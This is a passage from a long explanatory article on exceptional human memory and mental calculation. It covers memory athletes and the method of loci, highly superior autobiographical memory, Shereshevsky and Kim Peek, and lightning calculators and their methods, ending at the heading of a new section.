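The record for reciting pi from memory has also risen too fast for biology to explain. According to Nautilus, the record was 511 digits in 1973 and 10,000 in 1978. In 2015 Rajveer Meena of India recited 70,000 digits in 9 hours and 7 minutes, or about two per second. Akira Haraguchi of Japan has claimed 100,000. Human brains can't have changed much in 42 years, but more people competed, with better techniques.

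### Was Rajan born with a better memory?

S.F. showed that training can produce an exceptional digit span, but other exceptional spans may not come from training. The main test case is Rajan Mahadevan, an Indian memoriser who recited 31,811 digits of pi in 1981. Thompson, Cowan and Frieman studied him at length and concluded in *Memory Search by a Memorist* (1993) that he was born with an unusually large capacity for digits and letters. His letter span was well above normal, as one would expect if he had a large general capacity, which S.F. did not.

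In 2004 Ericsson and colleagues, with Mahadevan as a co-author, repeated the tests and got the same results but explained them differently. They argued that he had learned ways of coding digits during nearly a thousand hours of practice with pi. When they tested him on unfamiliar symbols, for which he had no codes, his span was about six.

Mahadevan's weaker memory for symbols is strong evidence against a large all-purpose short-term memory, which should hold symbols as well as it holds digits. Ericsson's account needs fewer assumptions, but the result doesn't rule out a narrower talent. Nobody measured Mahadevan's memory before he started to train, so he may have found digits unusually easy to learn, or simply enjoyed them enough to spend a thousand hours on pi.

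### What happens in the brain

Martin Dresler, a neuroscientist at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, and his colleagues published the best-known brain study of memory athletes in 2017. They recruited 23 of the world's top 50 memory athletes and compared them with people of similar age and intelligence. Seventeen of the athletes took a 72-word memory test and recalled nearly 71 words after 20 minutes, while the comparison group recalled about 40, according to Stanford Medicine's *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections* (2017).

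The researchers then ran a six-week experiment with novices. One group practised the method of loci for 30 minutes a day, another practised a short-term memory task, and a third had no training. The loci group's average recall rose from 27 words to more than 60, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *How to super-size your memory*. Popular Science reports gains of 35 words for the loci group, 11 for the short-term memory group and seven for the untrained group. Since the untrained group also improved, the method itself probably added about 28 words. Four months later, the loci group still recalled 22 more words than at the start.

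Trained novices thus came within about ten words of the world's best memorisers. That understates the difference in ability, because the list had only 72 words and the athletes recalled nearly all of them. The gap would presumably have been much wider on the 300-word lists that athletes learn in 15 minutes.

The athletes' brains differed from other people's mainly in functional connectivity, or how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. After six weeks, the loci group's patterns had become more like the athletes'. The study's abstract, reproduced by Stanford Health Care, reports that novices whose patterns became more like the athletes' also improved more, and that this held up to four months later. According to Scientific American's *Don't Forget*, the researchers found no change in the structure of the novices' brains, but *The method of loci in the context of psychological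 research* cites other studies in which grey and white matter changed after memory training.

The change in connectivity is good evidence that training can produce at least part of what distinguishes the athletes, but it doesn't show that anyone could become a champion. The researchers chose athletes who were already at the top, which left out people who had trained hard without success. They also matched the comparison group to the athletes on intelligence, so they couldn't tell whether champions are more intelligent than the average person.

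In *Durable memories and efficient neural coding through mnemonic training*, Wagner, Konrad and colleagues from the same group later found that the method of loci produced longer-lasting memories, while activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fell during the task. They interpret the lower activity as greater efficiency. In a newer analysis of the same scans, they found that patterns of prefrontal activity differed more from word to word in memory athletes than in untrained people as they studied, and that the patterns became more distinct in novices after training. This fits what S.F. found with his running times, since a memory is easier to retrieve when it isn't easily confused with others. But each group had only 16 or 17 people, so the details may not hold up.

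### Names but not faces

Memory champions are much less exceptional outside the tasks they train for. Ramon, Miellet and colleagues (2016), in *Super-Memorizers Are Not Super-Recognizers*, tested two men who had won the names-and-faces event at the World Memory Championships several times. One of them had learned 215 names in 15 minutes. Each man studied 96 photographs labelled with first names and surnames, and they scored 92 and 96 out of 96. The comparison students averaged 37.5 after studying the photographs for about as long.

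The researchers then gave the two men a standard test of recognising unfamiliar faces, which involved no names. The men scored 62 and 67 out of 102, well below 90, the usual cutoff for super-recognisers, people with an outstanding natural ability to recognise faces. They had learned to attach names to faces without becoming unusually good at recognising the faces themselves. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for forming memories, was no larger than normal in one man and smaller than normal in the other. Two people are too few to show whether champions in general are ordinary at recognising faces, but these two specialised in the event where a gift for faces should have helped most.

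Other studies have found similar results. In *Mental-Imagery-Based Mnemonic Training* (2022), Luan, Kawasaki and colleagues taught Chinese children and teenagers memory techniques based on imagery. The training improved their performance on long-term memory tasks but had no detectable effect on working memory, arithmetic, spatial ability or fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The two experiments had 26 and 54 participants, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit, though not a large one. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children who spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images also improved their short-term memory, but showed only limited gains on other tasks.

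A memory technique helps only with material it can encode. Coding items as running times works only for digits, while the method of loci works with anything a person can picture. Before his training, S.P. recalled two or three words out of 30 in the right order. Afterwards he could recall all 30 when he had four seconds for each. But his ordinary digit span rose only from 7 to 10, because most random digits didn't match the dates he knew. A retrieval structure may be more flexible than the codes stored in it, since S.F. once used his to recall a list of 14 names perfectly. These techniques don't help people much with remembering a conversation or where they left their keys, unless they stop to make an image. People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) can recall nearly every day of their own past without a technique, so their ability needs a different explanation.

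Some psychologists have treated memory span as a basic measure of intelligence, and among untrained people the two are related. S.F. raised his digit span more than tenfold through training, while his span for consonants stayed at about six. After someone trains for a memory span test, their score mostly measures the training and is no longer a good guide to their other mental abilities.

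## Do some people have extraordinary memory without training?

Memory champions need a technique and a lot of practice. Jill Price, a 34-year-old American, said her memory worked without either. In 2000 she wrote to James McGaugh, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, that since the age of 11 she had been able to name the day of the week for any date and say what she had been doing.

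In *The Discovery of Super Memories*, McGaugh describes testing her on public events from a reference book of daily news, because he had no quick way to check her private life. When asked about 16 August 1977, she answered at once that Elvis Presley had died. She could also give the date of an event, and she found a mistake in the book. In 2003 she gave the dates of the previous 23 Easters with one error and described what she had done on each, although she is Jewish. Easter can fall on any of five Sundays in a year, so someone guessing among them would have had about a 1 in 130 trillion chance of doing as well. McGaugh also checked many of her personal memories against a diary she had kept for years.

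McGaugh, Elizabeth Parker and Larry Cahill published the case in 2006, referring to the woman as AJ. The summary in UC Irvine's *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* describes her as a woman "whose remembering dominates her life". But her memory is selective. She has trouble remembering which key fits which lock, writes to-do lists, and is not especially good at learning facts by rote.

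### How researchers screen claimants

Many hundreds of viewers wrote to McGaugh's laboratory after a 2010 television programme about five people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM). A few who claimed to have HSAM did worse than ordinary people when McGaugh tested them.

*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (LePort, Stark and colleagues, 2016) describes the two quizzes that most researchers use to test people who claim this ability. The first has 30 questions on public events. Claimants must give the date of a named event in half of the questions, the event for a given date in the other half, and the day of the week in all of them. Those who get at least half of the 88 points go on to the second quiz, which has ten random dates from age 15 onward. For each date, they earn one point for the day of the week, one for a news event within a month of the date, and one for something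 that happened to them, and they need 65% to pass.

The second quiz alone would be easy to cheat on. The examiners usually can't check a personal memory, so they give the point for any memory offered. A person who invented ten memories and worked out ten weekdays by arithmetic, as calendar calculators do, would score 20 out of 30 and pass without remembering anything. The first quiz is harder to cheat on, because arithmetic gives only the weekdays of the 15 dates that the examiners supply. Someone could still prepare for it by studying old news.

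The best evidence therefore comes from personal facts that researchers could check. McGaugh's team asked 11 of the highest scorers about facts such as what happened on their first day at school and the date of their last final exam at college. People rarely prepare for such questions, and few could fake the answers. The high scorers got 85% right, and a comparison group got 8%.

By 2014 McGaugh had confirmed about 50 cases, and Cockerill (2026), in *Teen Discovered With a Memory More Powerful Than 99.9% of The Population*, still puts the total below 100. Most of the known cases are people who heard about the research and came forward, so the count doesn't show how common HSAM is. The quizzes may also miss some people. McGaugh suspects that some of those he turned away remember their lives vividly but don't attach dates to their memories.

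### Ordinary memories for everything else

Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, reviewed 20 studies, eight of them about a single person. All 20 found exceptional memory for the person's own life. Recall was close to complete. A man known as GC remembered something for 15 of 18 dates. He also scored about 12% better on a public events quiz at 80 than he had at 75.

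People with HSAM get ordinary scores on most other tests. Their intelligence is generally in the normal range, and three of the five studies that measured digit span found average results. The Psychologist describes HK, a blind man of 20 who remembers every day since he was about 11 but scores normally on standard tests of short- and long-term recall. The main exception is matching names to faces. People with HSAM tend to do this better than others, though McGaugh found that the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

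The age of the memories probably doesn't fully explain this contrast, although laboratory tests usually ask people to recall new material soon after learning it, whereas HSAM concerns events from long ago. In an experiment that Talbot and colleagues describe, an experimenter chatted with each participant, asking about their weekend and telling an anecdote in return. A week and a month later, the people with HSAM were excellent at recalling what they had said themselves but no better than anyone else at recalling the experimenter's anecdote. Both came from the same conversation and were equally old, so the difference must lie in whose life they concerned.

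### Open to false memories

People with HSAM are right about 97% of the details that researchers can verify. *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda and colleagues, 2013) tested whether they also resist false memories, comparing 20 people with HSAM to 38 without it.

In one test, participants studied lists of 15 words related to a word that was not on the list, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" for "sleep". Afterwards the HSAM group wrongly recognised 70.3% of the missing words and the controls 70.8%. In another test, participants saw photographs of two thefts and then read descriptions containing six false details. The HSAM group accepted 2.65 of the six on average, significantly more than the controls' 1.92. However, when the researchers asked participants whether they had seen those details in the photographs, the two groups made about the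 same number of mistakes.

The researchers also mentioned to participants footage of the crash of United Airlines Flight 93 on 11 September 2001. No such footage exists, but 20% of the HSAM group and 29% of the controls reported having seen it. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Patihis and colleagues conclude that people with HSAM rebuild their memories from fragments, as everyone does, and that these memories are usually accurate unless something misleads them. Their results rule out a memory that works like a video recording. They are weaker evidence of how easily a suggestion could change what someone with HSAM remembers of their own life because, as Talbot and colleagues point out, the tests used material such as word lists. The plane crash test came closest to measuring personal memory, and the HSAM group did slightly better on it, if anything.

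### Why the memories last

LePort and colleagues measured how fast the memories fade. They telephoned 27 people with HSAM and 20 controls and asked what had happened on each day of the past week and on the same dates one year and ten years earlier. A month later they called again, without warning, and asked about the week before the first call.

Both groups gave a similar number of details about days in the past week. For days a month earlier, the HSAM group gave about 18 more details per day than the controls. The difference was about 17 for days a year earlier and 14 for days ten years earlier. But people with HSAM do forget, and between the first call and the second they lost about 15 details for each day they had described.

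LePort and colleagues infer that people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) take in no more than others do but keep it for longer. The evidence that they take in no more is weak. Participants had two minutes to describe each day, and nearly everyone ran out of time when describing the past week, so the time limit could have hidden an early advantage. The researchers repeated the test without a time limit and again found no reliable difference, but each group had only five people.

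Rehearsal is one explanation for the slow forgetting. Recalling a memory strengthens it, and some people with HSAM pass the time in traffic jams, or lull themselves to sleep, by thinking about what happened on the same date in earlier years. LePort and colleagues suggest that HSAM may even be a unique form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). On a questionnaire about obsessive habits, their participants with HSAM averaged 31.75 points, close to the 33.3 of patients with OCD and far above the 10 of healthy people in a study from 1970. But their own controls averaged 23, so the gap with healthy people is much smaller when both groups take the questionnaire under similar conditions.

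Talbot and colleagues found several people with HSAM who had no obsessive symptoms, so obsession can't be a requirement. Going over every day of one's life might take only a few minutes a day, though they argue it would take far too long. A 40-year-old whose memories begin at 11 would have 29 earlier versions of today's date to review. BB, a student with HSAM, took about two seconds to find a memory and 12 to fill it in. At that speed, the 40-year-old could review all 29 in under seven minutes. The bigger problem for this theory is that, with one review a year, each memory would have to last a year before its first review, and memories of ordinary days rarely last that long. Patihis and colleagues also note that not everyone with HSAM reports such a habit.

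Another explanation is consolidation, the process by which the brain stabilises a new memory after the event. Stronger consolidation would explain why the groups perform similarly after a week but very differently after a month. Rehearsal during those weeks would also explain this, and LePort's results don't show which is responsible. Several brain-scan studies found unusual connections between the hippocampus and other regions, but their findings conflict on which connections are stronger and which are weaker, so they don't settle the question either.

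Or people with HSAM may be better at finding memories that others also have. BB's results hint at this. Three months after his first test, researchers retested him on 50 dates for which he had reported a memory and 50 for which he had reported none. This time he reported a memory for 43 of the first set and 15 of the second. If those 15 memories were real, he already had them at the first test but failed to retrieve them. In another experiment, people with HSAM were faster than controls and gave more detail even when asked about the last time they did a certain thing, so their advantage doesn't depend on being given a date.

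Talbot and colleagues consider the evidence strong for better retrieval and suggestive for better consolidation. That seems right, but retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because nobody can retrieve a memory that has been lost. HSAM probably involves both, with rehearsal helping some people.

### Can they forget on purpose?

Two studies from 2025 tested whether people with HSAM have unusual control over their memories, since a person with so many might need a strong ability to suppress them. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, gave six tests of such control to DT, a 33-year-old journalist with HSAM, and to 20 similar men. In one, he had to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour. His results across the tests were ordinary.

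People with HSAM could forget words on instruction about as well as other people in *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory* (Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues, 2025). The study showed words to 12 people with HSAM and 30 controls, who were told after each word to remember it or forget it. Five minutes later, the instruction to forget had lowered recognition by 10 percentage points in the HSAM group and 12 in the controls. The HSAM group had more activity in several brain regions, both when they first saw a word and when they tried to forget it. Santangelo and colleagues think people with HSAM process everything more deeply and then have to work harder to discard it.

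Neither study tested the memories that make HSAM remarkable. Word lists don't test autobiographical memory, and a five-minute delay is far too short to reveal a difference, since people with and without HSAM remember even their own lives about equally well for a week. The results do make it unlikely that HSAM comes from a general inability to forget.

### When the memories won't stop

Price described her memory as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". In *For a teen with a rare memory condition, the past constantly hijacks*, Dolan (2026) reports on a teenager who also has constant, involuntary memories. But McGaugh found that most people with HSAM enjoy the ability and lead active lives. TL, a 17-year-old whom researchers at the Paris Brain Institute studied in 2025, can control her recall. The researchers guess that this control is related to how vividly she imagines the future,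 according to Nautilus.

Some people with HSAM have had depression or anxiety, while BB, GC and DT are healthy. It's hard to say how often the memory itself causes distress, because people troubled by their memories may be more likely than others to write to a scientist. Price, for example, contacted McGaugh because she wanted help.

The practical benefits are modest. McGaugh's participants include an actress, a violinist and a television producer, but he saw no sign that their memories gave them an advantage over their colleagues.

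### Shereshevsky's street

Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter, had a very different kind of memory. In the 1920s his editor noticed that he never took notes and sent him to the psychologist Alexander Luria, who studied him for almost 30 years and called him "S." in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). When Luria read him lists of up to 70 words or numbers, Shereshevsky repeated them forwards or backwards. He learned a table of 50 digits in about three minutes. Luria also reports that Shereshevsky could still recall the old lists when tested without warning some 15 years later.

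Trained people can memorize at least as fast as Shereshevsky did. Johannes Mallow, the memory athlete who learned 504 digits in five minutes, was about six times as fast. Shereshevsky stands out more for how long he remembered the lists, but the evidence for that is largely Luria's word. Luria soon gave up trying to measure the limits of this memory and described it instead, so his book doesn't show how often Shereshevsky failed or how an ordinary person would have done on the same tests.

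Shereshevsky also used the method of loci, which he seems to have discovered for himself. He imagined the items he had to remember along a street he knew, often Gorky Street in Moscow, and recalled them by mentally walking down it. His mistakes fit the method too. He once left out an egg because he had imagined it against a white wall and failed to see it as he walked past. Later he became a professional memory performer, which gave him plenty of practice, and he made his images larger and simpler.

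Shereshevsky may still have had a natural advantage. He told Luria that sounds made him sense colours, textures and tastes, a condition called synaesthesia. These sensations could have helped him notice when he recalled a word wrongly. Luria studied them in experiments, but we rely on Shereshevsky's own testimony for what he felt.

The same images crowded in as he read and distracted him from the meaning of a passage, and he struggled with metaphors and abstract ideas. He found faces hard to remember because they changed with every expression. He memorised a table of numbers without noticing that they followed a simple progression. At one point he tried to forget old lists by writing them down and burning the paper, but it didn't help.

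### Kim Peek's books

Kim Peek (1951–2009), an American who helped inspire the film *Rain Man*, was a savant. A savant has one outstanding skill alongside a developmental condition or a marked general impairment. Peek was born without a corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. His overall IQ was 87, but he scored very high on some parts of the test and very low on others. He needed his father's help with everyday tasks such as buttoning his clothes.

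The psychiatrist Darold Treffert and Peek's doctor, Daniel Christensen, wrote that Peek knew thousands of books by heart. They reported that he read a Tom Clancy novel in 85 minutes and, four months later, named a minor character, gave the page number and quoted several passages. For years he also answered audiences' questions about history, sport and postal codes, so there's little doubt that he knew an enormous number of facts.

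The number of books is much less certain. Answering questions about a book is far easier than reciting it, and a few quotations don't show that someone knows the whole text. A good test would be to pick books at random from those he said he knew, ask him to continue from random lines, and count the errors. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The scans of his brain don't explain his memory, since most people born without a corpus callosum, as he was, have no such ability.

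### Exceptional for one kind of material

A person with a better memory overall should remember digits, faces, stories and personal events well without using a technique. None of these people has met that standard. Shereshevsky comes closest because he could learn almost any list, but he used images to do it and was poor at remembering faces. Peek's knowledge ranged widely, but nobody measured how readily he learned different kinds of new material.

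A person can excel at one kind of memory without excelling at another that seems closely related. Fehr, Staniloiu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural correlates of free recall of “famous events” in a “hypermnestic” individual*, studied PR, a man in his fifties who was far better than similar people at recalling historical events. On most other memory tests he was average or somewhat above, and he was below average at remembering complex nonverbal material.

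Highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) is the best evidence that extraordinary memory can arise without deliberate training, because researchers have confirmed it in dozens of people and checked many of their answers. But these people's extraordinary memory is for their own lives. They have ordinary digit spans and, a week after a conversation, remember the other person's story no better than anyone else.

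## How do lightning calculators work?

Lightning calculators do long calculations in their heads, often faster than other people can on paper. Unlike memory champions, who only have to store and recall digits, they have to change the digits, hold the results and then change those too, usually too fast to form a mental image for each number.

Zerah Colburn (1804–1839), the son of a poor Vermont farmer, was six when his father began to exhibit him. According to MacTutor's *Memory, mental arithmetic and mathematics*, at eight, in Europe, he multiplied two four-digit numbers instantly but hesitated when both had five digits. He also factored 247,483 into 941 and 263, and recognised that 36,083 is prime. His main method was to break numbers into factors. For example, he disliked squaring 4,395 directly, so he split it into 293 × 15, squared 293 and multiplied the result by 15 twice.

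His English rival, George Bidder, toured as a calculator from the age of nine and became a successful engineer. Bidder worked by sound. He could multiply two nine-digit numbers after hearing them once, but would have had to read them about four times.

Colburn lost his ability as he grew up. *Organ of Calculation*, a note in a medical journal from 1845, describes the loss as sudden and treats calculating boys as proof of phrenology, the belief that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain. More likely, as MacTutor suggests, school left him too little time for the hours of daily practice that calculating takes. Bidder, however, kept his powers all his life.

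### Comparing the times

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in the ordinary way takes 8 × 8, or 64, one-digit multiplications, and multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000. Dividing that count by the time taken gives a rough speed that can be compared across problems of different lengths.

MacTutor lists four multiplication times for Johann Dase (1824–1861), a German performer. Wim Klein, a Dutch calculator, needed about two minutes to multiply any two ten-digit numbers, according to Martin Gardner's 1984 review of Steven Smith's history of calculators for The New York Review of Books. Shakuntala Devi, an Indian performer, multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds at Imperial College London in 1980, according to Warne's *Who Was Shakuntala Devi?* (2026). World Mental Calculation's *Mental Calculation World Cup 2024* (2024) lists Aaryan Shukla of India, then 14, as the winner of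 the event for multiplying eight-digit numbers. He had ten minutes, and his score implies 28 right answers and three wrong ones.

| Calculator | Digits in each number | Time | One-digit multiplications per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dase | 8 | 54 seconds | 1.2 |
| Dase | 20 | 6 minutes | 1.1 |
| Dase | 40 | 40 minutes | 0.7 |
| Dase | 100 | 8 hours 45 minutes | 0.3 |
| Klein | 10 | About 2 minutes | 0.8 |
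| Devi | 13 | 28 seconds | 6.0 |
| Shukla | 8 | About 19 seconds | 3.3 |

Dase slowed to about a quarter of his speed as the numbers grew, although each small multiplication was as easy as before. He probably spent the extra time keeping track of his place and resting. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss thought that a skilled person with a pencil could have done the 100-digit problem in about half the time.

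Devi's time is hard to believe because it would make her nearly twice as fast as the 2024 champion, on longer numbers. Warne accepts the record, which Guinness still lists, and points out that a computer department chose the numbers and her answer was right. Smith called the time "unbelievable" because it was so much faster than any earlier one. The right answer proves that she could do the multiplication, but her time depends on when the clock started. Smith describes performers who were already calculating while they asked for a number to be repeated or wrote it slowly on a blackboard.

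Competitions are better evidence, because everyone gets the same problems and the same time. At the 2024 World Cup, Shukla also solved ten addition problems, each with ten 10-digit numbers, in 78 seconds, or about 13 digits per second. He found ten square roots to eight significant digits in 34 seconds. He has since come second to Wenzel Gruss of Germany, according to *Calculation League Finals Results*. World Mental Calculation's *Junior Mental Calculation World Championship 2025* (2025) describes a contest among about 80 young people that also produced unusually many high scores.

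These calculators are much slower when a problem doesn't fit a method they have practised. One surprise task in 2024 was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. That takes 50 one-digit multiplications, fewer than a single problem in the main event. Yet only two of the 35 competitors, neither of them Shukla, got two questions right in ten minutes.

### One multiplication, step by step

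Most people learn to multiply from right to left and write down a row of working for each digit. This is a poor method for mental arithmetic because every row has to be remembered until the end. Hunter (1962), in *An Exceptional Talent for Calculative Thinking*, explains how calculators avoid this by starting from the left and adding each new product to a running total. For 123 × 456 the steps are:

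| Multiply | Product | Running total to remember |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 400 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 × 50 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| 100 × 6 | 600 | 45,600 |
| 20 × 400 | 8,000 | 53,600 |
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 54,600 |
| 20 × 6 | 120 | 54,720 |
| 3 × 400 | 1,200 | 55,920 |
| 3 × 50 | 150 | 56,070 |
| 3 × 6 | 18 | 56,088 |

At each step of a multiplication, the calculator must remember the two original numbers, the running total and which products are still to be added, but can forget the earlier totals. The first digits of the answer settle early, so a performer can start announcing it while still working out the last digits.

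Hunter had about seventy students try this method. They found it easier than their usual one, but after an hour of practice they could still get lost at almost any step. They could find each product easily but had trouble adding it to a total they had to recall while also remembering which step they were on.

Most World Cup competitors use cross multiplication instead, which finds the answer one digit at a time. The calculator adds up all the products that belong in one column, writes the last digit and carries the rest:

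| Column | Products | With the carry | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×6 = 18 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Tens | 2×6 + 3×5 = 27 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 1×6 + 2×5 + 3×4 = 28 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Thousands | 1×5 + 2×4 = 13 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 1×4 = 4 | 5 | 5 | none |

Here a calculator who can see both numbers and write down each digit of the answer as it comes has to remember only the sum of the current column and their place. Even with two eight-digit numbers, a column has at most eight products, so the sum never reaches 1,000. Klein and Bidder had a harder task when they heard the numbers and gave the answer aloud.

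According to Gardner's review in The New York Review of Books, professional calculators know the multiplication table up to 100 × 100, though they often deny it on stage. This lets them multiply two eight-digit numbers by treating each as four pairs of digits, which cuts the number of multiplications from 64 to 16.

### Aitken and his numbers

The best-documented calculator is Alexander Aitken, a New Zealander born in 1895 who became professor of mathematics at Edinburgh. Hunter interviewed him over a year, gave him problems and recorded many of his answers. At an earlier demonstration, Aitken squared three-digit numbers almost instantly and four-digit numbers in about five seconds. He found square roots, correct or nearly correct to five digits, in two or three seconds.

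Aitken multiplied 123 by 456 using only two products. He saw that 123 × 45 is 5,535 and 123 × 6 is 738, and combined them to get 56,088. He then took about a second to check the answer by dividing it by 8 and then by 9, which left 779, or 41 × 19. The answer had to be right because 123 is 41 × 3, 456 is 19 × 24, and 3 × 24 equals 8 × 9.

He could do this because he knew many numbers well. When someone mentioned the year 1961, he saw at once that it was 37 × 53, also 44² + 5² and 40² + 19². He recognised such facts without trying, and on walks he had to stop himself from factorising car registration numbers.

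Other calculators often refused division problems, but Aitken was good at them because he knew how to swap an awkward divisor for an easy one. To turn 1/59 into a decimal, he divided by 6 and put each new digit of the answer after the remainder to make the next number to divide. Ten divided by 6 is 1, remainder 4. He put the 1 after the 4 to make 41, which divided by 6 gives 6, remainder 5. He put the 6 after the 5 to make 56, which gives 9, remainder 2, and so on. These digits give the decimal 0.0169…. At every step he needed only the remainder and the digit he had just found. The method works because 59 is one less than 60, and feeding the digits back corrects for the difference.

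Aitken thought his ability to store a result and recover it later was what set him apart. In one session he recited 26 digits of 4/47, talked with Hunter for 52 seconds about where the decimal would repeat, and then gave the remaining 20 digits correctly. This was easier than it looks, because he needed only the last remainder and the last two digits to continue. But he also noticed that the digits 1914 were three times 638, which had come up earlier, so he clearly remembered more than that.

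Aitken was not a child prodigy. He scored 143 out of 200 in arithmetic when he entered secondary school. His interest began at 13, when a teacher showed the class how to square 47 by multiplying 50 by 44, which is easy, and adding 3². Aitken practised intensively for the next four years. He thought his ability declined after 1923, when he first used a calculating machine and saw no point in multiplying large numbers himself.

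Hunter's account depends heavily on what Aitken said about his own thinking, but the timings support it. Aitken first tried to turn 1/697 into a decimal by long division and gave up after four digits. Then he noticed that 697 is 17 × 41 and produced eight decimal places at one a second.

### Working results in long-term memory

Rüdiger Gamm, a German calculator, did badly at arithmetic in school. At about 20 he started training for a television quiz show, for up to four hours a day. AuntMinnie's *PET explores the mind of a math prodigy* (2001) reported that by 26 he could work out 53 to the ninth power and divide 31 by 61 to 60 decimal places. The division is easier than it sounds. The decimal repeats after 60 places, and each of the last 30 digits is 9 minus the digit 30 places earlier, so anyone who knows this only has to calculate the first 30.

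*Basic and Exceptional Calculation Abilities in a Calculating Prodigy* (Pesenti, Seron and colleagues, 1999) attributed the prodigy's skill to efficient long-term memory, knowledge of methods and a good short-term memory. He knew the two-digit squares by heart and gave each in just over a second. Multiplying 68 by 76 required seven steps and six intermediate results, but after some practice he did it in about five seconds. He could repeat 11 digits, but his span for letters was normal, like S.F.'s span for consonants.

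In 2001 the same group published brain scans of Gamm and six people with ordinary calculating skills. All seven used areas involved in handling numbers and images. Gamm also used areas that help people remember events, and the researchers concluded that he kept his intermediate results in long-term memory. That would make his skill similar to S.F.'s use of retrieval structures. The timings and the digit spans fit this explanation, but the scans alone are weak evidence because they show only one expert.

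Training studies are better evidence that the skill can be learned. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (Minati and Sigala, 2013) describes an experiment in which the psychologist James Staszewski trained two undergraduates for at least 175 hours over three years. They became much faster at multiplying, partly by remembering more and partly by finding better methods.

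### The 13th root of a 100-digit number

The 13th root of a 100-digit number is the number that gives the 100-digit number when raised to the 13th power. Performers choose cases where the root is a whole number, which makes finding it a much smaller problem, although it sounds far harder than multiplying two eight-digit numbers.

The smallest 100-digit number is 10⁹⁹, and its 13th root is

10^(99/13) ≈ 41.2 million

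If a 100-digit number has a whole-number 13th root, that root lies between about 41.2 million and 49.2 million, so it has eight digits and begins with 4. Its last digit is the same as the last digit of the 100-digit number, because raising a whole number to the 5th, 9th or 13th power leaves its last digit unchanged. For example, 7⁵ is 16,807. The calculator therefore has to work out only the six digits in between.

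The calculator can find most digits of the 13th root from the start of the 100-digit number, using logarithms. If the number begins with 500, its logarithm is about 99.699. Dividing by 13 gives 7.669, the logarithm of about 46.7 million. Because of this division, a 1% error in the number changes the root by less than 0.1%. The first six digits are enough to place the root within a range of about 32. If the number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, its last two digits then determine the last two digits of the root, which leaves only one candidate, so the calculator needs just eight of the 100 digits.

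The feat is still hard, because the calculator has to know or work out logarithms to six or seven decimal places and divide accurately. But they don't manipulate 100 digits, and the feat would be harder if the root were not a whole number.

The problems that the psychologist Arthur Jensen gave Devi in 1988 can be simplified even more. One was the seventh root of 170,859,375. The root lies between 10 and 20, since 10⁷ is 10 million and 20⁷ is 1.28 billion. It also has to end in 5 because the number does, so it must be 15. Another was the cube root of 61,629,875. That number is a little below 400³, or 64 million, and also ends in 5, so the root is 395. Devi averaged six seconds on the cube roots that Jensen timed, which is fast but doesn't require extraordinary arithmetic. The seventh root of a 33-digit number took her 40 seconds.

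Special numbers can make multiplication easy in the same way. At ten, Truman Safford of Vermont reportedly squared 365,365,365,365,365,365 within a minute, and the 36-digit answer in MacTutor is right. But the number is 365 repeated six times, so he could have squared 365 to get 133,225, multiplied that by the numbers from 2 to 6, and added the results in a regular pattern.

In 1904 a performer called "Marvelous Griffith" multiplied 142,857,143 by a professor's nine-digit number as fast as he could write. Seven times 142,857,143 is 1,000,000,001, so Griffith could get the answer by imagining the professor's number written twice in a row and dividing by seven. An accomplice had probably called out 142,857,143. Dead Reckonings' *Lightning Calculators III* (2008) mentions other shows in which accomplices supplied convenient numbers. Newspapers could easily report such feats as ordinary multiplication.

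### An abacus in the head

Many fast calculators in Asia learned on an abacus and, with practice, came to calculate on an imagined one. On a Japanese abacus, each rod stands for one digit and has a bead worth five above a bar and four beads worth one each below it. To show 7, the user moves the five and two of the ones to the bar. The rod has too few beads left to add 4, so the user takes away 6 and moves a one on the next rod to the left, which makes 11. People who do this mentally read the answer from the positions of the imagined beads, so they have little to put into words.

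*Abacus in the Brain* (Tanaka, Seki and colleagues, 2012) describes a Japanese professor who had trained at an abacus school for three years as a child and twice reached the final of a national competition. After a stroke at 57, she could still do arithmetic and use a real abacus, but she could no longer hold a steady image of one in her mind. Thirteen months later, the image had returned. Pictures of an abacus then disrupted her memory for digits, but pictures of faces didn't, which is good evidence that she used a mental image of an abacus to remember them.

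Experts also seem to use their brains differently. In *Neural Processing Mechanism of Mental Calculation Based on Cerebral Oscillatory Changes* (2020), Belkacem, Kiso and colleagues compared non-experts with people who had trained for 6 to 27 years, and concluded that the experts relied more on spatial processing.

People who stay at an abacus school for years may have been good at it from the start, so studying experts can't show whether ordinary pupils can learn the method. In a trial published in 2016, David Barner and colleagues randomly assigned 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven when it began, to three years of either abacus lessons or other mathematics teaching. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic abilities did not improve. Those who began with better spatial memory gained the most. Ordinary pupils can therefore learn to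 use a mental abacus, though they may not all be able to become champions.

### Calendar savants and the prime-number twins

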